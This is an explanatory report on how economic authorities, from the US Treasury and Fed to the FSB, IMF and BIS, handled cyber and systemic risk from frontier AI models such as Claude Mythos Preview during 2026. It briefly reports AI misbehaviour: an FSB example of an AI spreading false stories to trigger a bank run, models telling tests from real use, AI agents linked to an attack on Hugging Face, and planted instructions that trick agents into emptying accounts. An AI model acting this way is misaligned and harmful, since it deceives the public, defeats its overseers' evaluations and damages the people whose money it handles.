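# How finance ministries and central banks are dealing with frontier AI risk

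## Finance ministries, central banks and the risks of frontier AI

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced one, Claude Mythos Preview, that by Anthropic's own account could find flaws in widely used software and combine them into working attacks. Since then, finance ministries, central banks, financial supervisors and the international bodies they run or fund (together, the "economic authorities") have treated such models as a possible threat to the financial system. These authorities spend public money, set interest rates and inspect banks, but none of them is responsible for deciding whether a company may release an AI model, which limits what they can do about one.

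### What each institution can do

A finance ministry (the Treasury, in the United States and the United Kingdom) runs the government's budget, taxes and borrowing, and usually drafts financial legislation. In a banking crisis, it decides whether to put taxpayers' money into a failing bank. Like other government departments, it can influence a private AI company by proposing a law or asking to meet its chief executive.

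Central banks issue the currency, set short-term interest rates and lend to sound banks that have run short of cash. Most of them also run or oversee the systems through which banks pay one another, so a cyberattack on those systems affects them directly. In an emergency, a central bank can create and lend as much money as a bank needs to meet withdrawals, but this does not repair the bank's computer systems.

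Bank supervisors have the most direct power to give banks orders. They grant and withdraw banking licences, set the minimum capital a bank must hold against losses, inspect banks, require them to fix problems and impose fines. Some supervisors are part of the central bank, as at the Bank of England. In the United States, the central bank, the Federal Reserve, shares supervision with other agencies. Supervisors' rules also cover technology as part of operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep critical services running, or restore them quickly, when its systems fail or are attacked.

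All of these supervisory powers apply to firms that do financial business, and AI developers don't take deposits or write insurance. In the US, a council of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary can put a non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision, but only if at least 85% of the company's revenues or assets are financial. Supervisors can reach somewhat further through banks' suppliers. Banco de España's *Financial Stability Implications of Technological Disruption in Cyber Security* (2026) describes how the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025, makes banks manage the risks of their technology suppliers, and how European supervisors now directly oversee critical third parties. These are outside suppliers, such as cloud companies, on which many financial firms depend at once. Supervisors can use this route for a model that banks buy, but not for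 one that no bank has bought and that an attacker uses against banks from outside.

In the EU, the European Commission has powers over the models themselves, rather than finance ministries or central banks. The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced models. It initially identifies these models by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model, then assess and reduce its risks. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever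 is higher, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

Even this is not a licence, since a developer does not need the Commission's permission before release. Financial supervisors have only an indirect role. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that a separate authority may check the high-risk AI systems that financial institutions use, which would include software for scoring loan applicants. Phoebe Seers reported for Reuters in August 2026 that Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, had told finance ministers that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

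### The international bodies

Banks and software cross borders more easily than laws do, so economic authorities also work through a handful of international bodies.

| Body | Members | Powers | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | 191 countries | Treaty obligations on members; conditions on loans | Reviews of national economies, forecasts, financial stability reports, loans |
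| Bank for International Settlements (BIS) | 63 central banks, which own it | None over governments or banks | Research, banking services for central banks, a home for standard-setting committees |
| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | Authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, international institutions, standard setters | Peer pressure; no legal force | Risk assessments, recommendations, agreed standards |
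| G7 finance track | Finance ministers and central bank governors of seven rich democracies, with EU representatives | Political agreement only | Joint statements, expert papers, exercises |
| G20 finance track | The same offices in 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Political agreement only | Joint statements, mandates to the FSB and others |

Of the five, only the IMF can impose binding obligations, and it imposes them on governments. Members accept duties by treaty and borrowers accept loan conditions, but neither gives the IMF authority over an AI company.

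The FSB matters most on frontier AI, but its authority is easy to overrate. The FSB's *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) traces its origins to a forum that the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors set up in 1999, whose mandate G20 leaders widened in London in April 2009, during a global banking crisis. The FSB has no treaty basis and describes its method as "moral suasion and peer pressure". Members agree on minimum standards and commit to adopting them at home. These members include the authorities that write and enforce financial rules in the large economies, so an FSB standard on banks can become national law fairly smoothly. A request about the release of AI models is harder to carry out, because the officials who agree to it mostly do not control such releases at home.

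### What AI researchers worry about

Which models count as "frontier" changes as the field advances. A model that led the field in 2024 is ordinary by late 2026. The AI Act's computing threshold is one attempt to define the category numerically, and the Commission may revise that threshold. The broadest common reference on the risks is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts wrote or advised on, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and effects on society at large. Four kinds of risk recur in discussions of frontier models, and they roughly fit these categories.

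The most familiar risk is misuse, in which a person directs a model to do harm. Examples include fraud and help with biological or chemical weapons. For banks, the most pressing form of misuse is cyberattacks, especially those that exploit zero-day vulnerabilities. These are software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them, so no patch exists when an attacker first uses them. Bengio and colleagues write that in one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software. They leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such tools.

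AI can cause harm even when nobody misuses it. An AI agent pursues a goal by using tools and taking actions, such as creating files or handing tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. If an agent had access to a payments system, a misread instruction could lead to a thousand wrong transfers before anyone checked. Bengio and colleagues make the general point that autonomy leaves people less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

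Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can readily stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for this at the time but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. They also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which weakens the tests meant to give warning. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, has a separate heading for assessing this risk.

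The remaining worry is that AI could disrupt the economy, chiefly through jobs. Economists disagree about how much new work will replace the work AI automates. Early evidence in Bengio and colleagues' survey showed no effect on overall employment, but some decline in demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The survey has no chapter on finance, so finance officials would have to work out for themselves how a wave of cyberattacks or lay-offs would affect banks. The central concept for that analysis is systemic risk.

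### Systemic risk, with ten banks

Systemic risk is the risk that one failure, or several at once, stops the financial system as a whole from working. Its opposite, financial stability, is the system's ability to keep making payments, lending and trading under stress. Neither can be assessed by adding up the risks of individual banks, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of a serious outage in a given year. If each bank runs its own systems and an outage at one does not affect the others, the outages are independent. The chance that all ten go down in the same year is then 0.01 to the tenth power, or 10^-20, which is once in a hundred billion billion years.

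Now suppose all ten banks rely on one supplier, which has a 1% chance of failing each year, and nothing else goes wrong. Each bank still faces a 1% risk, but the chance that all ten go down at once is now also 1%.

The expected number of banks down in a year is 0.1 (ten times 0.01) in both cases, so an inspector who visits the banks one at a time would see no difference. Counting the years with an outage would misleadingly make the shared supplier look safer. Some bank has an outage in about 9.6% of years (one minus 0.99 to the tenth power) if the banks are independent, but in only 1% of years if they share a supplier. In those years, however, all ten banks are down at once and nobody can make payments.

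Even partial dependence on a shared supplier greatly raises the chance of losing all ten banks. If the supplier has only a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, and independent faults make up the rest of each bank's 1% risk, the chance of losing all ten is about 0.1%. That is a tenth of the figure for full dependence, but about a hundred million billion times the figure for independent banks. Economic authorities therefore care a great deal about which software and which cloud companies banks have in common, and about any tool that makes flaws in shared software easier to find.

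The arithmetic leaves out how long an outage lasts and what customers do in the meantime. When one bank is down for an afternoon, people pay with another card. Banco de España's economists argue that isolated cyber incidents are unlikely to matter much for financial stability. In their view, an incident becomes systemic only if attacks are simultaneous, severe and prolonged, and hit several banks or a supplier that many of them use. They cite two studies of real attacks, one in which an attack on banks' technology suppliers disrupted payments and left banks short of ready cash, and another in which depositors moved money out of banks after attacks. In spring 2026, Banco de España saw no evidence of an immediate systemic threat from AI and warned against alarmism.

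"Systemic risk" also has meanings outside finance, which can cause confusion when AI officials and finance officials meet. Under the AI Act, a model can itself carry "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* ties the label to "high impact capabilities", whether or not banks are involved. Bengio and colleagues use the term for risks that arise as widespread use of AI changes behaviour, organisations and society. From here on, this report uses the term in its financial sense.

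### What worried financial officials before 2026

Economic authorities were thinking about AI well before Claude Mythos Preview, but mostly about financial firms' own use of it, for tasks such as detecting fraud, pricing loans and summarising documents. The FSB's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (November 2024) is the best record of their views at the time. It deals mainly with this use and with four weaknesses that it could make worse.

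One risk was the concentration of suppliers. Banks that wanted AI relied on a few makers of specialised chips, a few cloud companies and a few developers of ready-trained models, and some firms were active in several of these markets. Another risk was correlated trading and lending. The FSB warned that if many firms base decisions on the same models and data, a shock could hit them "as if it were a single institution". It gave the example of firms all switching off their automated systems at the same time, which would deepen the stress. Model quality was also a concern, because banks had trouble checking models whose reasoning they could not explain and whose training data they could not see.

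Cyber risk was the fourth. The FSB already expected generative AI to lower the barriers for attackers, and it cited research in which language models carried out successful attacks on their own. It thought attackers might gain more than defenders in the short run, because banks were adopting the technology more cautiously than criminals were. But most of the central bank cybersecurity experts in a survey the FSB quoted saw more benefits than risks for security.

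The FSB gave less space to fraud, disinformation and misaligned AI. To illustrate misalignment, it described an AI system, instructed to maximise profit, that spreads false stories about a bank to start a run while betting that the bank's shares will fall. This comes close to what AI researchers mean by a misaligned agent. The example took up one paragraph, and the recommendations focused instead on collecting better data on how financial firms use AI, checking whether existing rules suffice, and building supervisors' skills. The FSB said officials should talk to AI developers, but made no recommendation on whether or when developers should release a model.

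In October 2025 the FSB followed up with a report, summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025), on how authorities can monitor AI adoption and firms' reliance on a small number of suppliers. In June 2026 the FSB (2026) asked for comments on 12 practices for financial institutions adopting AI, from board oversight to the handling of suppliers. Frontier models were a concern by then. According to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*, the FSB noted that it had not developed the practices specifically for the risks of these models, though several would help a bank respond.

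## The US Treasury and Federal Reserve after Claude Mythos Preview

On Tuesday 7 April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), called the heads of several of the largest US banks to the Treasury building in Washington to warn them about Claude Mythos Preview. Officials had previously thought of AI mostly as something banks use, but they were now worried about a model that attackers might use against banks and that few people outside Anthropic had tried.

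### Who was in the room

The meeting was private and stayed out of the news for two days. The fullest account is Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the discussion. They named five chief executives: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, whose bank was among the first companies to receive the model, could not attend. Many of the executives were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the biggest lenders. According to CNBC's sources, cited in OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*, the bankers had gathered for a dinner early that week when they were called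 to the Treasury.

All of those details come from anonymous sources. The Fed declined to comment, and neither the Treasury nor Anthropic responded to Reuters, whose report Claims Journal ran as *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on the record. He told Fox News on 10 April that Bessent had brought the bankers to the Treasury "along with Jay Powell" and gone through the cyber risks. It is therefore well established that both officials met the bankers to discuss cyber risk, but much less clear what they told them. The sources give only the general aim of making sure that banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems.

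Some of Bloomberg's unnamed sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was systemic risk and had nothing to do with the Trump administration's separate quarrel with Anthropic. Powell did not say this himself, but it is plausible, because the Fed has examiners who know the banks' operations well and regulators class every bank at the meeting as systemically important.

Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model's public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic, however, had presented the restriction as its own decision, made because the model could expose unknown software flaws, and said it had been discussing the model's cyber capabilities with US officials. Both accounts could be true. But the Treasury and the Fed had no power to block a release, so any agreement depended on Anthropic's willingness to keep it.

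### What was known about the model

Nearly everything the public knew about Mythos in early April came from its developer, Anthropic. The company said the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that more than 99% of them were still unpatched. Anthropic therefore couldn't publish most of its evidence without revealing unpatched flaws to attackers, and outsiders couldn't verify much of the claim.

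Bloomberg pointed out that none of Anthropic's published examples specifically involved a financial institution. The closest was a browser flaw that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's banking site. But banks use the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else. A flaw in a widely used operating system is like the shared supplier in the ten-bank example, because it exposes all ten banks at once. US officials saw a further change in the model's ability to link several flaws together on its own, on a scale no human team could match, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, a Financial Times report from the following week.

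Anthropic released the model only through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to press reports, about 40 companies had access, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic described a somewhat wider group, made up of named launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

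The idea was to let companies that maintain important software find and fix its flaws before anyone hostile had a similar tool. This would work only if the fixes reached the computers that needed them before rival models caught up. Anthropic warned that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate". By mid-April its competitor OpenAI was already sharing a model tuned for cybersecurity, GPT-5.4-Cyber, with selected security firms and researchers.

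### Was the alarm overdone?

The New York Times' *Bessent and Powell's A.I. Anxiety* mentions sceptics who called the move fearmongering or marketing. The marketing charge has an obvious basis, since a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also implies that the product is very good. A senior executive at a large bank in Europe told the Financial Times that the matter was obviously serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was too early to know.

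The best independent check came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version later did so in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The apparent improvement is also uncertain, because if the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would still have at least three more than the older one nearly one time in five. However, an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate. At 30% per attempt, five independent attempts would produce at least one success about 83% of the time. In a real bank, the attacker's odds would probably be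 worse, because a failed attempt can alert the security team and make the next one harder.

These results undercut the claim that Mythos was only marketing. A government body with no stake in Anthropic's sales found that the model could carry out a long attack without help. Dimon, whose bank was testing the model, said it revealed many vulnerabilities that needed fixing, but JPMorgan was a Glasswing partner and so not wholly independent.

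The sceptics have a stronger case about the consequences for banks. In its test, AISI did not check Anthropic's count of thousands of flaws, and the model's success on a simulated network does not show that it could stop payments at a real bank, let alone at several banks for days. Banco de España saw no evidence that spring of an immediate systemic threat, which was a reasonable view. Still, warning banks made sense even if a systemic attack was unlikely, because a meeting takes little effort and banks need time to patch their systems.

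### The spring meetings

A week after the Treasury meeting, finance ministers and central bank governors arrived in Washington for the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. They had expected to discuss war in the Middle East, government debt and strains in private credit. The Financial Times said Mythos dominated the discussions, while *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite*, a Bloomberg report published in The Star, said the war did. Both describe officials who wanted information and mostly didn't get it.

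Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic as a responsible company but said of the model that "if it falls in the wrong hands, it could be really bad". She told Bloomberg Television that everyone wanted a framework but she did not think one existed. Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England, who also chairs the FSB, called the development a very serious challenge. He said at Columbia University that events in the Gulf had seemed like the latest test until people learned that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

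Bailey also said that if officials write rules too early, they may miss the target and distort how the technology develops, but if they wait too long, things can get out of control. John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said the tools' ability to find or exploit flaws had advanced faster than many people expected.

Access to the model was uneven. JPMorgan was testing it, and Morgan Stanley and BNY said they were too. Senior executives at a large bank and a financial infrastructure group in Europe told the Financial Times they had not had the chance to test it, and some European regulators said they had not been kept informed. The Star reports that the American head of one European bank had been promised a briefing, and that several European officials planned to press their US counterparts to share what they could.

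How much this mattered depended on the software. When Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw in an operating system, its customers in Frankfurt get the same patch as those in New York, so European banks could benefit from Glasswing without taking part. But no one was going to search for flaws in programs a bank had written for itself unless the bank or its suppliers had a comparable model.

The Star reports that the FSB, the usual international forum, had mostly stayed in the background on cyber risk because some members were reluctant to share sensitive information in a group that includes China. That left much of the work to smaller groups such as the G7, whose finance chiefs discussed AI governance that same week without agreeing on what to do next.

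### The Treasury had already banned Claude

On 2 March, five weeks before the bank meeting, Bessent announced on X that the Treasury was ending all use of Anthropic's products, including Claude, at President Trump's direction. Reuters (2026), AFP's *US Treasury says stopping use of Anthropic's tech* (2026) and Salcedo's *Anthropic Loses All US Treasury Contracts, Bessent Says* (2026) all reported the statement that day.

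The dispute behind it began when Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand for unconditional military use of its models. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out, and the Pentagon said it would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Bessent wrote that "no private company will ever dictate the terms of our national security". In the same week as the bank meeting, a federal appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's label while Anthropic challenged it.

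The ban and the warning were consistent because they dealt with different problems. In March, the government was deciding whether to remain Anthropic's customer, while in April the Treasury was preparing banks for attacks that might involve Mythos or a similar model from another company. Cancelling a government contract would not stop such attacks. The warning is, if anything, more credible because it came from an administration that was in court against Anthropic and had little reason to advertise its products.

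The ban had a practical drawback. By mid-April, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg, the Treasury's technology team was trying to get access to Mythos to look for vulnerabilities. The Treasury had cut itself off from Anthropic, which made the model, six weeks earlier. On 17 April, Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) took the meeting as a sign that relations might be improving.

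### From a warning to a patching programme

The Treasury was already working on AI in banking before April, but with a different emphasis. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* describes a common vocabulary and a risk framework that the department produced with industry groups to help banks manage their own use of AI. The department had also started a series of discussions with the office of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), the group of regulators that Bessent chairs. The department's *Treasury Launches the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Innovation Series* lists fraud detection, lending decisions and cybersecurity among the uses of AI that regulators needed to keep up with.

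After the Mythos warning, the Treasury devoted the third roundtable in its AI series to cybersecurity. The meeting, on 27 April, included banks, insurers, asset managers, technology firms, regulators and the companies that run market infrastructure (Treasury Department, *AI Innovation Series*, 2026). Such meetings let firms compare problems but do not oblige anyone to act, and the council's powers over non-bank companies do not reach AI developers.

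In May, Lawder of Reuters quoted Bessent as saying that the Treasury had been working with the 11 largest banks to fix vulnerabilities and would then work with smaller regional and community banks. Bessent expected similar leaps from Google's and OpenAI's models and said the government was consulting both companies and Anthropic. He was confident of a "smooth transition".

One reason for Bessent's interest emerged in June, when *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that financial institutions had warned him that advanced models could threaten critical infrastructure, including the Fed's own payment systems. The best known of these is Fedwire, which banks use to send one another large sums instantly. In the first quarter of 2026 it carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion, or roughly $4.6 trillion per working day.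 Private alternatives don't have the capacity to replace it, which makes it a single point of failure whose outage would be systemic. Banks, the Treasury and the Fed had spent years looking for other ways to move money in an outage, and Mythos made that search more urgent.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that gave the Treasury formal duties on frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, says the department had 60 days to work with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. The three agencies would set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", an unusual task for a finance ministry, and then design a voluntary framework for such models.

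That part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release, as A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out. In Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the order and called on Congress to make its protections mandatory. If the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are applying it consistently. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the government could widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public.

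The order also directed the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, where companies and agencies can coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm which ones are real and decide which to fix first. Another part dealt, at least within the United States, with the uneven access that had worried officials in April. According to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), the order directed agencies to help operators such as community banks and rural hospitals get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

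Congress was asking for something similar. A letter to Bessent on financial-sector cybersecurity, dated 3 June and published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cited a Pentagon programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws and had found more than 2,100. It suggested that such programmes could use the same AI tools as attackers, but for defence.

By mid-July the clearinghouse was running under the name Gold Eagle. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) reports the White House's claim that Gold Eagle was already collecting reports of flaws from several industries and helping to get patches installed. But banks had a reason to hesitate, because the Treasury had promised them that their vulnerability scan results would stay private and not reach regulators, while Gold Eagle was set up to share findings across government.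 In American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, said the main risk was handing over sensitive flaws without knowing who would see them or how the information might be used.

A voluntary clearinghouse depends on banks reporting flaws early, and a bank that expects its supervisor to punish it for a flaw will be slow to report one. FedScoop reported in June that some cyber experts also doubted that the Treasury was the right department to lead the clearinghouse. Bessent answered that the largest banks had the strongest cybersecurity departments, so other industries could learn from them.

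### The argument over liability

By September, Amodei had published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models, with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk. *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026) reports that members of both parties raised worries about AI when Bessent appeared before the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September. He said his department had been "working on safety nonstop since the release of Mythos", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He also said officials had held talks with AI developers and the financial sector after the July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had traced the attack to its own AI agents.

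Bessent's main proposal was to keep developers legally responsible for the harm their models cause. He accused the companies of offering to slow down in exchange for a waiver of liability, and urged Congress to refuse. This conflated immunity for harm done by a model with the much more limited request in Amodei's essay, a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked on voluntary standards. OpenAI had come closer to what Bessent described by backing an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI.

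Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful, and it doesn't require the Treasury to judge a model's safety. But it is weakest in the disaster that economic authorities fear most, an attack that stops payments across the country. The losses could be larger than any one company could pay. Banks would need cash the same day, but a court would take years to divide the blame among the attacker, the developer, the maker of the faulty software and the banks that hadn't patched it.

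### The Fed, and runs that take minutes

The Fed said less than the Treasury about frontier models, and what it said was mostly about cyber defence. Kevin Warsh, Trump's nominee to succeed Powell as chair, told senators at his confirmation hearing that the central bank needed to be proactive about cyber risks from AI. In December, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told a House committee that the Fed was working closely with the financial sector to understand how firms were using AI models to find and patch vulnerabilities. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* noted that her remarks largely repeated Warsh's.

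Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's board, raised a different danger on 16 November, from AI agents that manage people's money. He said that agents could spot a better interest rate, or a sign of trouble at a bank, and move deposits at once, "potentially accelerating runs that unfold in minutes" (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears*).

Banks lend out most of the money people deposit with them. If too many depositors withdraw at once, a bank has to borrow cash or sell assets quickly, often at a loss, and news of the losses prompts more withdrawals. Central banks and supervisors can interrupt this with an emergency loan or a sale to a stronger bank, but both take time to arrange. AI agents that withdrew deposits in the same second, in response to the same signal, would leave no time for either. This could happen without a cyberattack, and with agents that are widely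 used but less capable than frontier AI. The danger is closer to the correlated behaviour the FSB described in 2024 than to the attacks that worried officials in April.

The Treasury was more relaxed about AI agents. At a Senate hearing in November, Rebekah Jurata, a Treasury adviser nominated as an assistant secretary, declined to say who should pay if a rogue agent made an unauthorised transfer. When pressed on bank runs, she said the department was "more optimistic" about the opportunities. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* also cites the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, which argued that agents were not yet secure enough to access bank accounts because criminals could plant instructions that trick an agent into emptying an account. That weakness is real, but banks also have a commercial reason to keep out software that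 would move their customers' savings wherever interest rates are higher.

Also in November, customers of Wells Fargo, Bank of America, U.S. Bank and Chase reported disruptions to service. Bessent told CBS on 22 November that Americans should not worry. He said banks were updating their security because of advances in AI, and that the updates could cause glitches, much as a vaccine can leave a sore arm. He did not show that patching had caused these outages, though the comparison is reasonable in general. JPMorgan said attackers had targeted some of its outside suppliers, but that this was unrelated to the disruption. Hurried patching also carries a systemic risk, because if many banks install the same faulty update in the same week, they can all go down together without any attack.

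The agencies had weaknesses of their own. Shortly before the December hearing, an intruder got into systems at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which tracks money laundering, and the bureau took some of them offline. At the hearing, the head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, said his agency was concentrating on securing its public-facing websites. In November the agency had issued a supervisory framework for banks' use of AI, which again covers the models banks choose to run.

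### Talks with China

Bessent has also been the main US official in AI talks with China. He already managed much of the economic relationship, and AI was added to an agenda of tariffs and farm purchases. After Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Bessent said at the time that he doubted such talks would happen if China were ahead in the technology. In July, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report, based on five unnamed sources, that he would lead the US delegation.

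In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed trade and AI with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met at the White House later that week and agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report from November, confirms that Bessent had met He Lifeng to create the dialogue and calls Bessent the lead American official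 on relations with China.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two governments would set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents, and that he expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel could matter for banks because, if a payment system failed and each side suspected the other, a quick call might keep the failure from becoming a political crisis.

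The results so far are modest. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and he listed this among the trip's major achievements (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump, who had previously resisted limits on AI, announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" for it. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. None of these announcements specifically addressed banks or payment systems.

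The Treasury was tightening restrictions on China during the same weeks. A Commerce Department rule of 16 November further limited Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips, including chips they rent in data centres abroad. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent argued that the US lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. He was asking China to share its testing methods and warn of accidents while trying to keep it several years behind the US.

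## The IMF and BIS on how AI-enabled attacks could threaten the financial system

The US Treasury's worry about Fedwire was part of a broader argument about how AI could turn software flaws into a financial crisis. IMF economists made that argument in a short post in May 2026 and a longer note in June, and the IMF returned to it in its *Global Financial Stability Report* in October. In July, BIS economists added estimates of what an AI-run attack would cost. For these publications, both institutions relied on data from AISI, AI developers and security companies rather than running their own tests of AI models.

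### From a software flaw to a financial crisis

In *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks*, a post of 7 May 2026, the IMF described how AI-enabled attacks could threaten the financial system. Advanced models cut the time and money that attackers need to find and exploit flaws. Banks run much of the same software, so one flaw can expose many of them. Attackers could then hit several banks, or a supplier they share, at the same time. That could stop payments, leave banks short of cash, and cause customers and investors to lose confidence. There is good evidence for the first of these steps but little for the last.

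In tests, AI models have made software flaws easier to find and exploit. The IMF's June note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch et al., 2026), reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 84% on a test of turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, compared with 15.2% for the previous best model. Those scores are Anthropic's own, but AISI's independent tests support the same conclusion.

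Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret. Adrian and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which recorded 89% more activity by AI-enabled attackers in 2025 than in 2024. It also found that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they compromised to others on the same network. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intruders, and the 89% figure doesn't measure how much AI helped the attackers.

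Banks share operating systems, open-source code, cloud companies and payment networks, but nobody has measured this sharing well. Adrian and colleagues concede that few standard measures exist and that banks and their supervisors may not know where the worst concentrations are. In May, the IMF acknowledged that closed software written specially for finance offers some protection because attackers find it harder to target than open-source code. It expected this protection to wear away quickly as more developers trained capable models and some of those models leaked.

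The claim that a shared flaw would make several banks fail at once is mostly conjecture. Two banks can run the same faulty program, but an outsider may be able to reach it at only one of them, and an intruder who gets in may still not have access to the payment systems. The attacker must also want to disable several banks. A hostile state might, but a criminal gang usually wants money and may have no use for a general shutdown.

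The IMF's post and note give no example of an AI-enabled attack that stopped several banks at once. The closest cases Adrian and colleagues offer are a 2023 fault in the Bank of England's payment system and the February 2025 outage of TARGET, the system that settles payments between banks in the euro area. Both were technical failures. They are good evidence that trouble in one shared system spreads to markets, but not that an attacker could cause such trouble.

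The effects of halted payments are easier to work out. Suppose a bank must pay out $80 million today, expects $75 million from other banks, and starts the day with $10 million in cash. Normally, it ends the day with $5 million. If an attack stops the other banks from paying, it is $70 million short, even though its loans are as sound as the day before. The bank can borrow the money, delay its own payments (which leaves someone else short), or sell assets quickly. If many banks sell at once, which economists call a fire sale, prices fall and every seller's losses grow.

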